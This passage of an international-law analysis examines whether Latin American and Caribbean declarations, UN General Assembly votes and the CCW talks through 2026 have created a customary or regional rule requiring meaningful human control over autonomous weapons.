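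In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* cases of 1974, the Court accepted that custom could develop through practice based on the "debates and near-agreements" of a conference that had produced no treaty. The draft discussed in Geneva, known as the rolling text, might eventually play a similar role. But Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), saw convergence on "policy issues" in the text and urged negotiations to settle the wording. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC renewed their 2023 call for specific prohibitions and restrictions, warning that regulation was falling further behind technology. If they had thought a customary ban already existed, they would more naturally have demanded that states obey it.

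A call for a treaty is consistent with an existing customary rule but is not evidence of one. The International Law Commission warned that states sometimes conclude treaties because no rule exists. The wording of the Belén Communiqué and the CARICOM Declaration fits that explanation better than it fits the codification of an existing rule. A customary rule could still crystallise, but only through later practice.

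### Whether states mean the same thing by "meaningful"

Suppose three governments endorse meaningful human control. The first thinks a person must approve every strike. The second would let a weapon choose its own targets within an area and period that a commander has set in advance. The third requires only that engineers have tested the weapon and a commander has decided to deploy it. All three could adopt the Belén Communiqué, yet they would disagree about whether a given attack was lawful. A skeptic could fairly say that they have adopted the same text without accepting a common rule.

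Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from all of the UN's regional groups and found governments still divided over definitions and approaches to regulation after more than a decade of talks. Under the International Law Commission's guidance, differences of opinion on part of a resolution may show that states have not generally accepted that part as law.

The reply is that a rule can exist while states dispute its exact content, as the Commission acknowledged in its commentary on conclusion 1. For example, states generally accept the customary rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, but they often disagree about what is excessive.

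But governments that argue about proportionality agree on the test, which weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. They have no comparable test for human control. The three imaginary governments agree only that a person must decide to deploy the weapon. A customary rule limited to that would permit many of the weapons that the states at Belén and Port of Spain want a treaty to prohibit or regulate.

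## What the adopting states and others have done since

Nearly everything the governments at Belén and Port of Spain have visibly done between those meetings and December 2026 has been part of the effort to get a treaty. If they believed that the law already required meaningful human control, some of them would be expected to have acted on it, for example by protesting against another state's weapons as unlawful or writing the duty into orders for their own forces.

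### The votes in the General Assembly

In *Discurso del canciller Arnoldo André en la 78 Asamblea General*, André (2023), the foreign minister of Costa Rica, which hosted the Belén conference, said his country would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico, in line with what was agreed at Belén. He had just said that the world urgently needed "new governance frameworks" for cybersecurity, cybercrime and artificial intelligence. He thus presented the Communiqué as a reason to make rules, and he mentioned no existing rule on human control.

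Austria introduced the resolution that autumn with 42 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024). States have voted on a new one every year since. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from United Nations voting records, and those for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 figures are for the vote on 29 October in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. They come from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), in a newsletter published by Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva.

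| Year | For, against, abstaining | Against | Latin American and Caribbean states not voting in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | Did not vote: Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Belize, Dominica, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Venezuela |
| 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Abstained: Nicaragua. Did not vote: Dominica, Venezuela |
| 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Abstained: Argentina, Nicaragua (any absences not listed) |
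| 2026 (committee) | 163, 5, 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Abstentions not named |

None of the 29 states on the Belén list voted against any of these resolutions. Twenty-five voted for the 2023 text and 28 for the 2024 text, and the others did not vote. Venezuela missed both votes but co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, so its absences were probably not a protest. Argentina abstained in 2025, the only known abstention by a Belén participant. Nicaragua, which is not on the Belén list, voted in favour in 2023 and then abstained twice.

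Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists neither government among the delegations that explained their votes on autonomous weapons, although Argentina did explain its votes on the Arms Trade Treaty and on landmines. Argentina also voted against a resolution in which the Assembly "demanded" human control over nuclear command systems. France, Britain and the United States voted the same way, even though all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so Argentina's vote may not have been a rejection of the principle. Argentina opposed or abstained on several other disarmament texts that day. Its abstention on autonomous weapons may reflect its general diplomacy more than its view of the law.

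The votes in favour are no easier to treat as evidence of legal conviction, because the resolutions contain no rule on human control. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the 2025 text, in which states stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" to ensure accountability and compliance with international law. This is much weaker than calling meaningful human control paramount or indispensable. Twelve Belén participants still co-sponsored the resolution, including Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico, Barbados, and Trinidad and Tobago, presumably because the milder wording could attract more votes.

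The operative parts of the resolutions are about diplomacy. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reported that the 2024 resolution led to talks in New York open to all states, the first of their kind. In 2025 states called on the parties to the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", and in 2026 to "advance to negotiations".

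CARICOM's statements are similar. A month after the Port of Spain conference, Wallace told the First Committee on its behalf that these weapons raised questions about "the sufficiency of existing governance frameworks". States that thought existing law already contained the rule they wanted would be unlikely to say this. Two years later, Williams's statement for CARICOM, *First Committee*, mentioned autonomous systems once, in a list with cyber and space technologies, and did not mention human control over weapons. His subject was the UN's disarmament bodies, so the omission means little. No adopting state is known to have said, before or since, that customary law already requires meaningful human control.

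### The Geneva talks of 2026

Latin American governments were also prominent in the CCW. In September 2025 Brazil said there, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The group of experts drafting the text had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so states had agreed in advance to leave open whether the result would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on the elements, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The text was not yet public, and accounts of the meeting do not make clear what human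 control it requires. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, wrote that American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions.

Even strong wording on human control would be limited evidence of custom. Delegates who draft elements for an instrument whose status is undecided are not stating existing law unless they add that a particular element already binds their states.

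In October, Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. The seven states left the prohibitions and restrictions for the negotiators to write. On 23 October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, circulated a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks. He was acting as the incoming chair of a committee of the CCW's Review Conference, so the timetable is better evidence of what he thought the parties might accept than of Peru's own view.

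The conference met in Geneva in November. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed to develop rules by 2028, but that Russian opposition weakened the result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the United States had also resisted, and that the agreement did not settle whether the rules would be legally binding.

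This would have been a natural moment to say that the duty of human control binds every state whatever form the instrument takes, but no adopting state appears to have done so. Some may have kept quiet for fear of weakening the case for a treaty, but an unstated conviction cannot serve as evidence of custom.

### What the states have done at home

State practice would include a military manual that required human control, a law against buying weapons without it, or a decision to turn down such a weapon on legal grounds. There is little sign of any of these in the adopting states. As of December 2026, Trinidad and Tobago does not appear to have passed the law its Attorney General had planned to recommend. Such a law would best support the legal reading if its drafters gave compliance with international law as their reason, because a parliament can also ban a weapon it simply dislikes.

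Most of these states probably have no autonomous weapons of the kind they want a treaty to prohibit. Not having them would count as evidence of custom only if it were deliberate, and even a deliberate choice might have nothing to do with law. The classic authority on this point is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that states rarely brought such prosecutions and that custom therefore forbade them. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, replied that restraint could show a custom only if states were "conscious of having a duty to abstain".

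The Caribbean states have given a simpler explanation for their own restraint. Wallace told the First Committee that CARICOM's members were "neither manufacturers, exporters nor large importers of conventional weapons". Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, long before modern autonomous weapons were possible. These countries would have the same arsenals even without the idea of meaningful human control.

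Brazil, which has an arms industry and large armed forces, is a better test, as are Colombia and Mexico. If one of them rejected a weapon because its operators could not control it, and said the law required it to, that would be both state practice and *opinio juris*, but there is no known example.

### The states that build and use the weapons

A general customary rule would need support well beyond the region. Under the International Law Commission's conclusion 8, practice must be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent", although it need not have lasted for any particular time. The International Court of Justice said in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases that it should include the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected". Anyone identifying a rule about navigation, for example, would need to look at coastal states and the states where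 ships are registered.

For autonomous weapons, the obvious candidates are the states that develop and use them. Human Rights Watch listed China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as heavy investors in the technology, and none of the five voted for the 2023 resolution. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) records that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained in 2024, having voted in favour a year earlier. All six are either at war with Russia or worried about it, which suggests that caution about new limits extends beyond the largest powers. At the November 2026 conference, most states still favoured binding rules and those with the technology were still reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

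Caribbean governments could answer that they are specially affected too, because their citizens would suffer if gangs obtained these weapons. The Commission warned against equating "specially affected" with "powerful". In his dissent from the *Nuclear Weapons* opinion, Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana, a CARICOM state, argued that the test should depend on the consequences of using such a weapon, not on who owned it. But this argument only adds states to the group whose practice matters, and the developers still belong to that group. A rule about how armed forces use a weapon can hardly be general if the forces that have the weapon do not follow it.

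It is hard to establish whether they follow it. Citizen Digital reports that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and Løvold refers to reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Neither account proves that human control was absent, since a commander may have limited the area, targets and duration beforehand, and armed forces seldom publish such details.

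If some of these attacks did lack meaningful control, an advocate of the legal reading could still cite *Nicaragua v. United States*. The International Court of Justice held in that case that conduct contrary to a rule need not disprove it, provided that states generally treat the conduct as a breach. This argument would require other governments to complain that the attacks broke a rule on human control. One would expect the states that adopted the two documents to complain first, but they have asked for negotiations instead.

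The United States has moved away from the majority, voting for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against those of 2025 and 2026. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons called for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is practice by a specially affected state, and it goes part of the way towards requiring human control. But it was an internal policy that the Pentagon could rewrite, and the American delegation has preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol. It is therefore weak evidence that the United States considered itself legally bound to that standard, let alone to the stricter one that the adopting states want.

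Even if a customary rule forms, conclusion 15 exempts a state that objected while it was forming, for as long as the state maintains its objection. Such a state, known as a persistent objector, must state its objection clearly and make it known to other states. The exemption does not cover peremptory norms, the small class of rules, such as the prohibition of genocide, from which no state may depart.

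Russia's record comes closest, since it voted against the resolution in all four years. According to the UN General Assembly's *A/C.1/78/PV.28*, the official record of a 2023 committee meeting, Russia's delegate announced votes against four paragraphs as well as the whole text. A year later Russia opposed ten paragraphs and said that the resolution pursued an "unacceptable goal", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). India has been less consistent. It voted against the resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024, and was not among the states that opposed it or abstained in 2025.

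But a vote against a resolution is not an objection to a customary rule that the resolution does not contain. To protect itself under conclusion 15, Russia would have to say that it does not accept a customary duty of meaningful human control. It has had little reason to do so, because no adopting state has claimed that the duty exists. Governments with expert legal advisers usually respond when others assert that a new rule binds them. The opponents have concentrated on the mandate for negotiations, which suggests that they, too, regard human control as a matter for a future instrument.

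A general rule would still bind all other states if only one or two persistently objected to it. But if most of the states that make and use the weapons object, there is no general practice and therefore no rule, so no state needs an exemption.

### A rule for the region alone

Instead of claiming a general rule, an advocate could argue that the adopting states have bound only themselves. Conclusion 16 allows for particular customary law, which applies among a limited number of states. It requires the same two elements as general custom, but each state it binds must have accepted the practice as law, whereas general custom can bind a state that never took a position on it.

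The leading case is *Asylum*, a dispute between Colombia and Peru. After a failed military revolt in October 1948, the Peruvian government sought to arrest Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, the leader of a banned opposition party. In January 1949 he took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia declared him a political refugee and asked Peru to let him leave safely. Peru replied that he was an ordinary criminal and that Colombia had no right to decide the matter alone.

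The International Court of Justice held that a state invoking a regional custom, as Colombia did, must prove that the custom has become binding on the other party, by showing a "constant and uniform usage" accepted as law. Colombia cited many treaties and instances of asylum, but the court found them too contradictory and too influenced by "political expediency" to establish such a usage. It added that even if other Latin American states had accepted the custom, Colombia could not have enforced it against Peru, which had repudiated it by declining to ratify the Montevideo conventions on asylum of 1933 and 1939.

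In the Asylum case, Colombia could cite state conduct, since embassies had sheltered fugitives and governments had let them leave. The judges doubted whether those governments had acted from legal duty or from convenience. An advocate of a regional rule on human control of autonomous weapons would have to rely almost entirely on texts and votes.

A claim of particular custom can succeed where the practice is long and concrete. In *Right of Passage* (1960) the Court found that India had for over a century let Portuguese civilians and goods cross its territory to Portugal's enclaves. It upheld a right of passage for them but not for soldiers and arms, which had crossed only with permission. In 2009 Costa Rica also established a customary right against Nicaragua, on behalf of villagers who had long fished for food from the Costa Rican bank of the San Juan River. Nicaragua had never denied this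 right, and the Court treated its silence as significant.

That decision shows that a state can accept a local custom tacitly. Argentina's abstention in 2025 therefore does not by itself rule out acceptance, and it is certainly milder than Peru's refusal to ratify. But silence means acceptance only when there is a practice the government could have objected to. No neighbour has invoked a regional rule to ask Argentina to change a weapon or an order to its troops. It is not even certain whether Dominica or Saint Kitts and Nevis supported the Belén text.

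An advocate might have a stronger case for a customary rule among CARICOM states alone, since all fourteen members submitted the Declaration to the UN as their common view. But that rule would govern very little, because it would apply only among states that do not make these weapons and are unlikely to fight one another. It would not bind the outside powers whose weapons worry them. The Declaration's concern with policing gives the rule more scope, but a duty owed to other CARICOM states would be an indirect way to regulate how a government treats people on its own territory.

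The states also had a model for a regional rule in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, in which Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their region without waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm. Williams told the First Committee that CARICOM was proud to belong to a region with such a treaty. At Belén and Port of Spain, the governments could have undertaken not to acquire or use autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, even if no other states did the same, but they called for an international treaty instead.
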